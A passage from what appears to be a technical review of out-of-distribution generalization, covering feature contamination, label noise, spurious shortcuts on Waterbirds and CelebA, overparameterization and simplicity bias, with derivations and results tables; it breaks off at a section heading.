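A network's architecture thus determines how it extrapolates even when the data don't. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, review a proof that ReLU networks approach a linear function along any straight line away from the origin. Far from the data, these networks therefore extrapolate linear relations correctly and most others incorrectly. The paper argues that only a model restricted to an exact class of rules can identify what its data leave undetermined. In an example with a wave whose frequency changes with distance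 from the centre, such a model identified 56.3% of the distant test cases as determined by the training data. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers on those cases.

Whether data determine an answer thus depends on which rules one considers. For example, Aaronson and colleagues consider only sparse rules, which can exclude the rule that reverses its answer when a pixel is yellow. But a wrong restriction can increase errors. On a periodic task with four interacting inputs, Aguilar and colleagues found that errors were larger when they supplied the correct periodic features for only some of the inputs than when they supplied none.

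A little data from just outside the training range can also be enough to choose between rules. Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of input features for the sine task. They picked the periodic features in every trial when they validated just beyond the edge of the training interval, and in 81.3% of trials when they used cross-validation. For an image classifier, the equivalent data would be some labelled photographs from a slightly different camera.

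They also tested a classifier on images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. A ResNet trained to detect tumours on images from three of the hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 on data from those same hospitals. AUC is the probability that a random tumour image scores higher than a random normal one. On a held-out hospital, the AUC averaged 0.754 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.059. Converting every image to a common stain raised the average to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001.

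Colour clearly caused most of that failure, and the large differences between seeds fit the idea that training didn't determine how the model responds to new colours. But stain colour varied among the training hospitals, so training partly constrained that response. If tumours were more common in the images from one of those hospitals, colour was also a spurious feature in the training data, and the same correction would have removed that cue too.

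### Three ways a feature can enter the loss

Claims that ordinary training "ignores" nuisance features often run together situations in which the loss acts quite differently. A small regression model separates them. Let the target be $y = s + \rho n + \text{noise}$, where $s$ is a core feature with variance 1, $n$ is an independent nuisance feature with variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the prediction $as + bn$ is

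$$(a - 1)^2 + \tau^2 (b - \rho)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The coefficient $b$ is the model's sensitivity to the nuisance, and its effect on the loss depends on $\tau$ and $\rho$.

| Nuisance feature in training | Example | Best value of $b$ for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't vary ($\tau = 0$) | Green value of a pixel that is always red | Any value |
| Varies, unrelated to the label ($\tau > 0$, $\rho = 0$) | Tint | 0 |
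| Varies and adds information about the label ($\tau > 0$, $\rho \ne 0$) | Grass, when the animal's shape leaves doubt | $\rho$ |

If a feature doesn't vary in the training data, the loss doesn't depend on $b$, so the initial value and the optimiser determine it. Sensitivity to tint increases the loss. With $\tau = 1$, for example, a coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error. Grass is informative, so removing sensitivity to it increases the error by $\tau^2\rho^2$.

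Real training departs from this picture in three ways. With $n_{\text{train}}$ examples, chance correlations give the fitted $b$ a standard deviation of about $\sigma/(\tau\sqrt{n_{\text{train}}})$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this is 1 with 100 examples and 0.1 with 10,000, so a feature that varies little needs many examples before the loss constrains its coefficient. Feature contamination can make a nonlinear network learn tint no matter how many examples it has. If shape already determines the label, grass adds no information and the best $b$ is 0, but training with the logistic loss can still give grass a lasting weight.

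The distinction matters for remedies because adding random noise to every training input can almost completely remove the leftover weight on a feature that never varied, while hardly changing the weight on a feature that predicts the label. Suppose the noise has variance 0.09. The feature that never varied now varies without predicting the label, so the best $b$ becomes 0 and the leftover weight disappears. For a label-predicting feature with $\tau = 1$, the best value only falls from $\rho$ to $\rho/1.09$, about 92% of what it was.

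### The "geometric blind spot" theorem

Rajput calls the sensitivity that ordinary training leaves in the encoder a "geometric blind spot." The theorem concerns nuisance features that predict the label, although the name suggests directions about which the loss gives no information.

Its setting is close to the regression model above. The core and nuisance features are independent Gaussians with unit variance in every direction, and the nuisance enters the target with coefficient $\rho$. The predictor is $h(\phi(x))$, where the head $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, and it minimises the expected squared error exactly. Add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input coordinate. To a first approximation, the mean squared distance that the representation $\phi(x)$ then moves is at least

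$$\frac{\sigma^2 \rho^2}{L^2}.$$

The proof starts from the predictor with the lowest error, which is the expected target given the input and has slope $\rho$ along the nuisance. The head can multiply the encoder's slope by at most $L$, so the encoder's slope must be at least $\rho/L$. Squaring this and multiplying by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives the bound. With $\rho = 0.5$, $L = 1.4$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.0013.

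Rajput also calculates that removing the nuisance from the prediction increases the squared error by exactly $\rho^2$. The loss therefore penalises insensitivity to the nuisance, so the theorem belongs with the spurious-correlation explanation. The theorem doesn't cover features that are correlated with the label only through the core feature, or features that never vary. An extension to other losses has unspecified constants, and Rajput describes it as qualitative.

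The bound on the encoder also depends on the scale of the representation. Dividing the representation by ten and multiplying the head's slope by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the bound a hundredfold. The slope of the whole predictor remains $\rho$, and that slope determines the error when the nuisance shifts.

### Noise matching on CIFAR-10

Rajput compared several methods of training a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

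- Adversarial training alters each training image in the way that most increases the loss, within a small limit per pixel, and trains on the result.
- Noise augmentation trains on each image and a copy with random Gaussian noise.
- Noise matching, the proposed method, does the same and also penalises the distance between the representations of the two copies.

The layout score in the table is the average distance between images of the same class in the representation, divided by the average distance between class centres. Lower values mean tighter, better-separated classes. The Jacobian norm estimates how strongly the representation responds to small changes in the input. The last two columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the representation from the final block.

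| Training | Layout score | Jacobian norm | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.093 | 34.58 | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial | 1.353 | 2.99 | 67.3% | 63.8% |
| Noise augmentation | 1.074 | 13.09 | 78.7% | 73.7% |
| Noise matching | 0.904 | 8.08 | 79.6% | 72.9% |

Adversarial training produced the lowest Jacobian norm and the worst layout score. Rajput suggests that it reduces sensitivity in the attack direction while sensitivity in other directions remains or grows. But the layout scores in the table come from clean images, so they don't measure sensitivity. When Rajput added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score rose by 1.38 for ordinary training and by only 0.54 for adversarial training. Random noise tests all directions equally, which suggests that adversarial training made the representation less sensitive overall. Shrinking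 the whole representation also lowers the Jacobian norm without changing the layout score, which could explain some of the disagreement between them.

Noise matching improved the layout more than noise augmentation did, but it made almost no difference to accuracy. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from training on noisy copies. The complete network classified 80.51% of clean images correctly with matching and 80.27% without it. At a noise level of 0.1, it classified 74.16% correctly with matching, 74.40% without it, and 51.79% with ordinary training. In a separate comparison on chest X-rays, both methods had a worst-case accuracy of 82.5% across a range of shifts, and ordinary training had 62.5%.

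One would expect that gain if noise constrains directions that the original images left unconstrained, but noise also makes the function smoother and seems to help with clean images. The gain is weak evidence about the theorem, because nobody has shown that the directions of the added noise predict the labels in CIFAR-10. Noise can also do harm when it covers a core feature. In predicting molecular properties, ordinary training had an average error of 23.66 with noise on the atoms' descriptive features and 61.90 with noise on their positions, on which many of those properties depend.

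The CIFAR-10 figures come from a single seed, except for the layout scores and Jacobian norm of adversarial training, which are averages over three seeds. With one seed, the gap of about 0.2 points between noise matching and noise augmentation is too small to interpret, but the gain on noisy images of more than 20 points over ordinary training is unlikely to be chance. The study has no comparison with explicit penalties on the Jacobian. The theorem's bounds are 100 to 1,000 times too loose to predict the measured movement of the representation. A direct test would need images in which the experimenter could vary how strongly a known nuisance feature correlates with the label.

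## Learning of features unrelated to the label

Zhang and colleagues proved that feature contamination makes a simple ReLU network respond to background features such as tint. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data can also make a classifier respond to irrelevant features.

### How a neuron learns tint

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, with both equally common. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an input is a sum of features, each with its own direction $m_j$ and strength $z_j$:

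$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j\, m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\, m_j.$$

The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In training, the strengths are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The label sets the sign of the core features and has no effect on the background features. After the shift, the core features are distributed as before, but the background strengths lie between $-1$ and 0, as when a warm tint becomes a cool one.

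The setup rules out several other causes of failure. No background feature correlates with the label, the core features are enough to predict the label, and a linear rule could separate the two kinds of feature.

The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons. Each neuron's output weight is chosen at random to be $+1/m$ or $-1/m$ and then fixed. We call neurons with positive output weights cow neurons and those with negative output weights camel neurons. Training minimises the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$ plus a weak weight decay penalty. The hinge loss is zero once the margin $y f(x)$ reaches 1. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorise any of them.

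A neuron fires on an input when the weighted sum of that input is positive. Each update to a cow neuron adds to its weights the cow images on which it fires and subtracts the camel images on which it fires. The core features point in opposite directions for the two animals, so adding cows and subtracting camels both move the weights towards the cow's core features. The neuron then fires more often for cows and less often for camels. Zhang and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, a constant fraction of the neurons fire on nearly all examples of one class and hardly any of the other.

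This asymmetry is what makes the neuron learn tint. While the score margins are below 1, the push on a cow neuron's weight for background feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \cdot \mathbf 1\{\text{neuron fires}\} \cdot z_j \,\right].$$

Suppose that the neuron fires on 95% of cows and 5% of camels, and that the average strength of the tint is 0.5 for both. If firing hardly depends on the tint, the push is

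$$\tfrac12 (0.95)(0.5) - \tfrac12 (0.05)(0.5) = 0.225.$$

For a core feature with the same average strength, the two terms instead add up to 0.25. The network therefore learns tint almost as fast as it learns the animal's shape. In a linear network, every neuron responds to every image, so both firing rates are 1 and the push on tint is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. The push is also zero at the start of training if a ReLU neuron fires equally often for both classes, and it grows as the neuron begins to fire more often for one class than the other.

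A camel neuron has a negative output weight and fires mainly for camels. These two sign changes cancel, so the neuron also gains a positive weight on tint.

Gradient descent pushes neurons to respond to tint because this lowers the training loss. A warm tint makes cow neurons respond more strongly to cows and camel neurons more strongly to camels, which increases the score margin for both classes. A linear model can't gain margin this way because tint changes its score by the same amount whichever animal is in the picture.

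### What happens after the shift

A simplified network in which all neurons of each type are identical shows the damage. Suppose the core features contribute 1.5 to a neuron's sum for its own class and $-1.5$ for the other, while tint contributes 0.9 for either. For a cow, the cow neurons output 2.4 and the camel neurons output 0. Half the neurons are of each type, so the score is 1.2 and the loss is zero.

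After the shift, tint contributes $-0.9$. The cow neurons output only 0.6, and the score falls to 0.3, although the cow's shape hasn't changed. The hinge loss rises to 0.7, but the predicted label is still correct. If tint's contribution fell below $-1.5$, no neurons would fire and the score would be zero, so the core features would no longer affect the output. In a real network, small differences between the neurons would then determine the predicted label.

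The harm depends on the direction of the shift. If the tint becomes warmer and contributes 3, the cow neurons output 4.5 and the camel neurons 1.5, so the score is 1.5, higher than in training. Feature contamination therefore predicts harm mainly when a background feature moves against its training average. Weights left over from random initialisation are equally likely to do harm in either direction, so shifting one background feature both ways, across many seeds, would help distinguish the two explanations.

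Zhang and colleagues' main result is that, with high probability, the expected loss on the training distribution tends to zero as the number of features grows, while the OOD loss is of order 1 up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that in linear networks the weight on each background feature stays about as small as it was at initialisation, so the OOD failure is due to the nonlinearity.

The main theorem is about loss, and a classifier can label an input correctly and still have positive hinge loss on it, as in the example above. The theorem also assumes that the core features outnumber the background features by a factor of order $\log d_0$, where $d_0$ is the total number of features, so tint and the other background features contribute less relative to the core features as $d_0$ grows. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the error rate rises. In a simulation with 32 features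 of each kind, the training loss quickly approached zero and the loss after the shift stayed high.

### Background features with zero mean

The calculation above relies on the tint having a non-zero average. If the average is zero and firing is independent of tint, the push disappears. Firing does depend on tint a little, since a neuron with a positive weight $w_j$ on a warm tint fires more often when the tint is warm. Treating the neuron's sum as Gaussian, the remaining push is proportional to

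$$w_j \left[\varphi(q_{\text{own}}) - \varphi(q_{\text{other}})\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and each $q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability equal to the firing rate for that class.

For firing rates of 95% and 5%, both densities are 0.103, so the push is zero. For 95% and 30%, the difference is $0.103 - 0.348 = -0.245$, so the weight shrinks. For 70% and 5%, it is $+0.245$, so the weight grows. In both cases, the push depends on the weight the neuron already has. Unlike a non-zero average, it does not drive all the neurons in the same direction.

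Subtracting the average training image from every input should therefore remove most of the effect in this model, and many image classifiers already receive inputs with the average colour subtracted. The effect might persist in deeper layers, however, because ReLU outputs are never negative. The features passed to the next layer therefore usually have positive averages unless a normalisation layer recentres them.

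Zhang and colleagues relaxed other assumptions in simulations. They trained both layers, added bias terms, used the AdamW optimiser, and made the label depend on the length of the core part of the input instead of its sign. The weights on background features still grew with ReLU and three other activation functions. These simulations don't show whether centring the features would have stopped this growth.

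### Signs of contamination in deep networks

Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in trained image networks tended to activate often for a few classes and rarely for most others, which matches the first step of the mechanism. However, the later blocks of a ResNet-50 and all blocks of a vision transformer showed some of this asymmetry before training, so finding it in a trained network doesn't show that training produced it. The gap between a neuron's highest class average and its overall average was considerably larger in trained networks than in random ones, and smaller on OOD images than on ID images.

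They also changed the style of images while keeping the objects, and mapped which regions contributed most to the prediction. The object contributed less as the style became less like the training style. Contamination would have this effect, but so would anything else that makes the network respond less to objects in unfamiliar styles.

In another test, they added a brick-red border to every CIFAR-10 image and visualised the features that a ResNet learned. The features contained more red than those of a network trained on the original images. This shows that a deep network can encode a colour that doesn't help it predict the label, but it doesn't show that encoding the colour causes errors. The border was the same in every image, so the training loss could not have penalised a response to it.

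Two papers from 2025 support parts of this account, but neither tests all of it. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* found that irrelevant inputs kept changing the representations of small networks after training had converged, because individual examples still produced updates. This drift fluctuates, unlike feature contamination, which builds up in one direction. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* found that replacing half of the ReLU functions with linear and quadratic ones reduced errors outside the training range for polynomials and simulated moving objects. The paper attributes the gain to functions that suit the task better and leaves feature contamination to future work.

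### Students that copy robust encoders

In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network generalises well if it learns directly from a good representation. They used six pretrained encoders that cope well with distribution shift as teachers. Most came from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's representations of the ID training images without using their labels. Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each representation, again with ID data only.

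The experiment covered eight datasets with distribution shifts. Five are test sets for ImageNet classifiers, including drawings and unusual photographs. The other three contain wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), and sketches shown to encoders trained on photographs, paintings and clip art (DomainNet). The ImageNet rows below give averages over the five test sets. All figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for iWildCam, which are F1 scores averaged over species.

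| Data and encoder | Teacher, ID | Student, ID | Teacher, OOD | Student, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
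| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

On the ImageNet test sets, the students closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary ImageNet classifiers and the teachers. Zhang and colleagues say that the remaining gap wasn't a failure of copying, because students and teachers had similar ID accuracy. The students of the four ImageNet ResNets did come within 0.6 points of their teachers on ID images, while falling 8 to 12 points behind on OOD images. But for the ImageNet vision transformer, iWildCam and DomainNet, the students were 6 to 17 points worse on ID data too.

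Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because a student would copy any shortcut in the teacher's representation and both would make similar errors. But the student matches the teacher only on training images, and it may do so using different features. Suppose one number in the teacher's representation measures how cow-like an animal's shape is. If nearly every cow in the training images stands on grass, a student can largely predict that number from the grass, and so learn a shortcut that the teacher doesn't have.

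Unconstrained directions could also produce the gap, since a student can match its teacher on photographs and still compute something different for a drawing. A third possible explanation is feature contamination, in which a network learns features unrelated to the label. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to output the strengths of the core features, which is the ideal representation for that task. The network still put weight on background features, and its loss was small before the shift and large after it.

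The teachers were also trained on far more kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues discounted this because CLIP remains robust when its training data exclude images very similar to the test images. However, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that the pruned training set still contained at least 12 million drawings, paintings and similar images, compared with about 5,000 in ImageNet by the same strict count. A CLIP model trained only on natural images did noticeably worse on drawings.

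This objection fits some of the results. For the largest ResNet, the student trailed its teacher by 1.6 points on new photographs resembling ImageNet, but by 15.6 on sketches and 18.6 on a mixture of artistic renditions. However, a lack of drawings doesn't readily explain the 17.8-point gap on a set of difficult natural photographs.

Other distillation studies suggest that both the images and the training objective affect robustness. The students in *CLIP-CID* (2024) learned from 225 million web images and were more robust than comparable CLIP models trained without a teacher. In *CLIP-RD* (2026), changing how the student is compared with the teacher raised accuracy on ImageNet variants by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Neither study repeats Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A direct test would keep the objective fixed and vary only the range of images in the student's training data.

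Zhang and colleagues conjecture that broad pretraining keeps background features but represents them linearly, so that they interfere less with core features. They compared two CLIP encoders with an ordinarily trained ResNet on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A linear classifier identified an image's style with error rates of 0.06% and 0.19% from the CLIP representations, and 1.02% from the ResNet's. The CLIP encoders were also more accurate on an unseen style, at 91.6% and 85.7%, compared with 76.5% for the ResNet. So an encoder can be robust without discarding style. But the comparison can't establish that linearity made the CLIP encoders robust, because the three encoders were trained on different data.

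### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Feature contamination can occur even when every label is correct. Labelling errors can also make a classifier learn irrelevant features. If a photograph of a cow is labelled "camel", a rule based on the animal can't fit both that label and the correct labels on other cows. A classifier that fits every label has to use something else in the photograph, such as its tint or a pattern of pixels that no other image shares.

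Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors that the resulting weights can cause. Their classifier is linear, and the shift changes only nuisance features. The theorem applies to both spurious and background features, because it depends only on the weights and not on how they arose. Suppose that the classifier gives non-zero weight to $k$ nuisance features, with every weight between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift adds an independent random amount to each feature, with noise scale $\sigma$. On average, these amounts work against the weights with strength $\gamma$. If no score on the positive side exceeds $C$, and $C \le k\tau\gamma$, then an example on that side changes label with probability at least

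$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right).$$

Take 200 nuisance weights of size 0.1, an average shift of 0.5 against them, a noise scale of 1 and a largest score of 5. The exponent is

$$\frac{200\,(0.05 - 0.025)^2}{2 \times 0.01} = 6.25,$$

so the probability is at least $1 - e^{-6.25} \approx 0.998$. The shift lowers the score by $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 10$ on average, twice what is needed, and the noise in that figure has a standard deviation of only about 1.4. With 100 weights the average drop is exactly 5, the exponent is zero, and the bound says nothing. For Gaussian noise, an example with a score of 5 would then change label about half the time.

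The direction of the shift also matters. Suppose each of the 200 features shifts by 0.5 on average, but in a direction unrelated to the sign of its weight. The contributions then mostly cancel. The total change in score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so an example with a score of 5 changes label with a probability of about 0.0008.

Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They chose the shift to oppose each classifier's own weights, and there is no reason to expect a natural shift to do this. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. Without label noise, larger sets improved both. In a linear model, the harm can't grow indefinitely, because once the examples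 far outnumber the weights, the classifier can no longer fit most of the wrong labels and the random associations average out.

### Accuracy on the wrong line

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Sanyal and colleagues found that fitting noisy labels can reverse this pattern, and named the reversal "accuracy on the wrong line".

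The first experiment used coloured MNIST digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour was correlated with the label more strongly in the training data than in the OOD test data. Networks of different widths were trained until they fitted every training label. With little label noise, the networks that did better on ID data also did better on OOD data, but with more noise they did worse on OOD data.

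Colour is a spurious feature, so the result may reflect an ordinary shortcut more than the learning of irrelevant features. If colour follows the noisy label, noise makes the digit's shape a worse predictor of the training label but doesn't change how well colour predicts it, so training favours colour more. *Understanding Domain Generalization* treats a task whose core features predict the label imperfectly as equivalent to one with perfectly predictive core features and some label noise.

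The larger experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site, such as smokestacks and places of worship. In 90% of the training images, the site was in the region of the world paired with its kind. Sanyal and colleagues gave each label a 0.5 probability of being replaced and fine-tuned more than 400 models with various architectures, widths and training settings. The OOD images came from a later period and didn't have the artificial link between kind of site and region.

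| Training condition | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, region correlated with label, all labels fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, region correlated with label, all labels fitted | Negative |
| Noisy labels, region correlated with label, not all labels fitted | Positive but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no planted correlation | Almost none |

Neither label noise nor the spurious correlation reversed the relation on its own. The theorem suggests a reason. Fitting wrong labels puts weight on many features, and a natural shift is unlikely to move those features consistently against their weights. The weight on a spurious feature follows its correlation with the label in training, so a shift that weakens or reverses that correlation works against the weight. The satellite experiment therefore supports an explanation that combines noise with a spurious correlation,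 and gives little evidence that fitting noise with background features is enough to cause large OOD errors. The 50% noise rate is also far higher than expected in a carefully labelled dataset.

The row on incomplete fitting agrees with evidence that networks memorise most wrong labels after the first few passes through the data. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), networks trained with 20% label noise still predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five passes. By 200 passes they had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Accuracy on clean ID test data peaked between the third and sixth pass and then fell. Stopping early should therefore prevent most of the harm from fitted noise, but it should do less against feature contamination, which develops while the network is learning the core features.

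*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a nonlinear network trained on images that each contain a label-dependent signal and a random pattern. The same random patterns may also appear in the test images, which makes memorising them more harmful. For example, if the network has learned to associate the pattern in a mislabelled cow image with "camel", it can be more likely to misclassify another cow image that contains the same pattern.

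Removing label noise can also improve both ID and OOD accuracy. *Noise-Aware Generalization* compares examples across data sources to detect wrong labels. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four older datasets, its best method reached 95.4% on ID data and 89.0% on OOD data, compared with 88.5% and 84.6% for ordinary training. The OOD gain may follow from the larger ID gain, so the result doesn't show that the classifier had stopped using irrelevant features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can arise from pooling dissimilar OOD examples, which can conceal exceptions.

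## Experiments on data with a planted shortcut

The theorems about shortcuts concern networks much simpler than those used in practice. To test the same ideas on ordinary image classifiers, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and break its correlation with the label in the test data.

### Waterbirds and coloured digits

Coloured digits are the simplest example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* uses a version in which each 0 is blue and each 1 is red with a set probability, such as 90%. If the test images are coloured at random, a classifier that recognises shapes does as well as before, while a classifier that relies on colour is right only half the time.

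Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*). A classifier could mislabel all 56 and still be right on almost 99% of the training set, which is why researchers report worst-group error.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortcut was already in the data. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender helps to predict hair colour. Experimenters have less control over this shortcut than over a planted one, because portraits of men and women differ in many ways at once. Even Waterbirds isn't fully controlled. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that some of its labels are wrong, and a network can fit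 a mislabelled bird only by using something other than its species.

### Model size and worst-group error

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They used a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so all four groups count equally. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they fitted logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18.

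| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, widest networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone judging by that alone would have chosen the large ones. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. The study therefore shows that reweighting stops working in large models, but not that ordinary training gets worse with size.

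Reweighting works on a small model because the background no longer predicts the label once all four groups count equally. A small model that relies on the background then has a high loss because it misclassifies waterbirds on land. A large model can memorize the 56 images in that group, which brings the loss on them to zero whatever rule it uses for the other images.

### Memorising fewer examples

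Many rules fit all the training data, so fit alone doesn't determine which one a large model learns. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. They tested this on 3,000 simulated examples, each with 100 core and 100 shortcut coordinates. Each core coordinate is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise of variance 100. Each shortcut coordinate is an attribute, also $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise of variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of examples.

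The model learns the shortcut because that leaves fewer examples to memorise. The average of the 100 core coordinates is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign in 16% of cases. The average of the shortcut coordinates gives the attribute almost perfectly, and the attribute disagrees with the label in 10% of cases. A model that uses the core coordinates therefore has to memorise about 480 examples, compared with 300 for one that uses the shortcut.

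A small model had the lowest worst-group error in the simulation, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When half the examples were exceptions to the shortcut, which would leave 1,500 to memorise, large models did better than small ones. Large models also stopped doing worse when the shortcut was made noisier. They did worse than small models only when the shortcut coordinates were at least as informative as the core coordinates, as measured by the ratio of the noise variances. By the count above, this change would happen at a ratio of about 2, so the count is only a rough guide.

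Sagawa and colleagues also replaced the shortcut with pure noise, and a large model then had the lowest worst-group error. In these experiments, extra capacity hurt only when combined with a strong shortcut and a small minority group, which is evidence that excess capacity is not harmful by itself.

They proved a version of the result for linear classifiers with many extra noise coordinates. As in Puli and colleagues' example, using an example's noise coordinates to fit it makes the weight vector longer. The added length grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier relies on the shortcut, and with the size of the whole training set if it relies on a noisy core feature. If the shortcut is nearly noiseless and at most one example in 2,001 contradicts it, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The theorem's conditions are extreme, since they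 require at least 100 minority examples and therefore about 200,000 examples in total.

### Why discarding data helped

If training favours the rule that requires the least memorisation, removing majority examples should help, because the core rule then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining examples had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained with reweighting on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

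Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, but they have different effects in the linear model. Reweighting, like duplicating examples, leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, while subsampling produces a dataset in which the shortcut is wrong half the time.

On its own, the improvement from subsampling would be weak evidence for the memorisation account, since any theory of shortcut learning predicts that breaking the correlation helps. The contrast with reweighting is more informative, but it doesn't favour memorisation over geometric skew, which also predicts it.

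### Larger pretrained models

Pham and colleagues trained ResNets, other image networks and BERT language models of several sizes without reweighting. Larger models never had clearly higher worst-group error. Size made almost no difference for networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where negation words are the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. On CelebA, size didn't matter even with pretraining.

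These results are consistent with the earlier study, which also found no harm from size under ordinary training. They show that larger networks don't always rely more on shortcuts. But they can't show that capacity itself helped, because a larger pretrained network usually also starts with better features.

LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes were balanced in a suitable way. Balancing classes is easier than balancing groups because it requires only class labels. When they gave the smaller class more weight or sampled it more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed as training continued. They suspect that the networks overfitted the few blond men, whose images now counted for more. Discarding images from the larger class worked better on CelebA but made results worse on Waterbirds, where it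 removed more than two thirds of the already scarce landbirds on water.

### Simplicity bias

Memorisation can't explain why a network ignores a core feature that already fits every example. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, created such a case by joining two pictures into one. Images in one class show a handwritten zero above a car, and images in the other show a handwritten one above a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart in all 50,000 training images.

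Four standard architectures, including a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then replaced either the vehicle half or the digit half of each test image with the same half of a random image. Replacing the vehicle didn't change the predictions, but replacing the digit reduced accuracy to chance. A GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time, so the vehicles weren't too hard to learn.

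They also built artificial data with 50 coordinates to define simplicity exactly. A coordinate is simpler if it needs fewer thresholds to separate the classes. One coordinate needs a single threshold, while each of the others needs four because the classes alternate along it in five bands. Networks used only the simple coordinate, even with 2,000 hidden neurons and 249 banded coordinates.

Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was the less accurate predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels. Each of the other coordinates, now with seven bands, could still predict all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, but the same networks reached 100% without the simple coordinate. Simplicity bias can thus reduce accuracy even when the distribution doesn't change.

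#### Why small networks learn the simple feature

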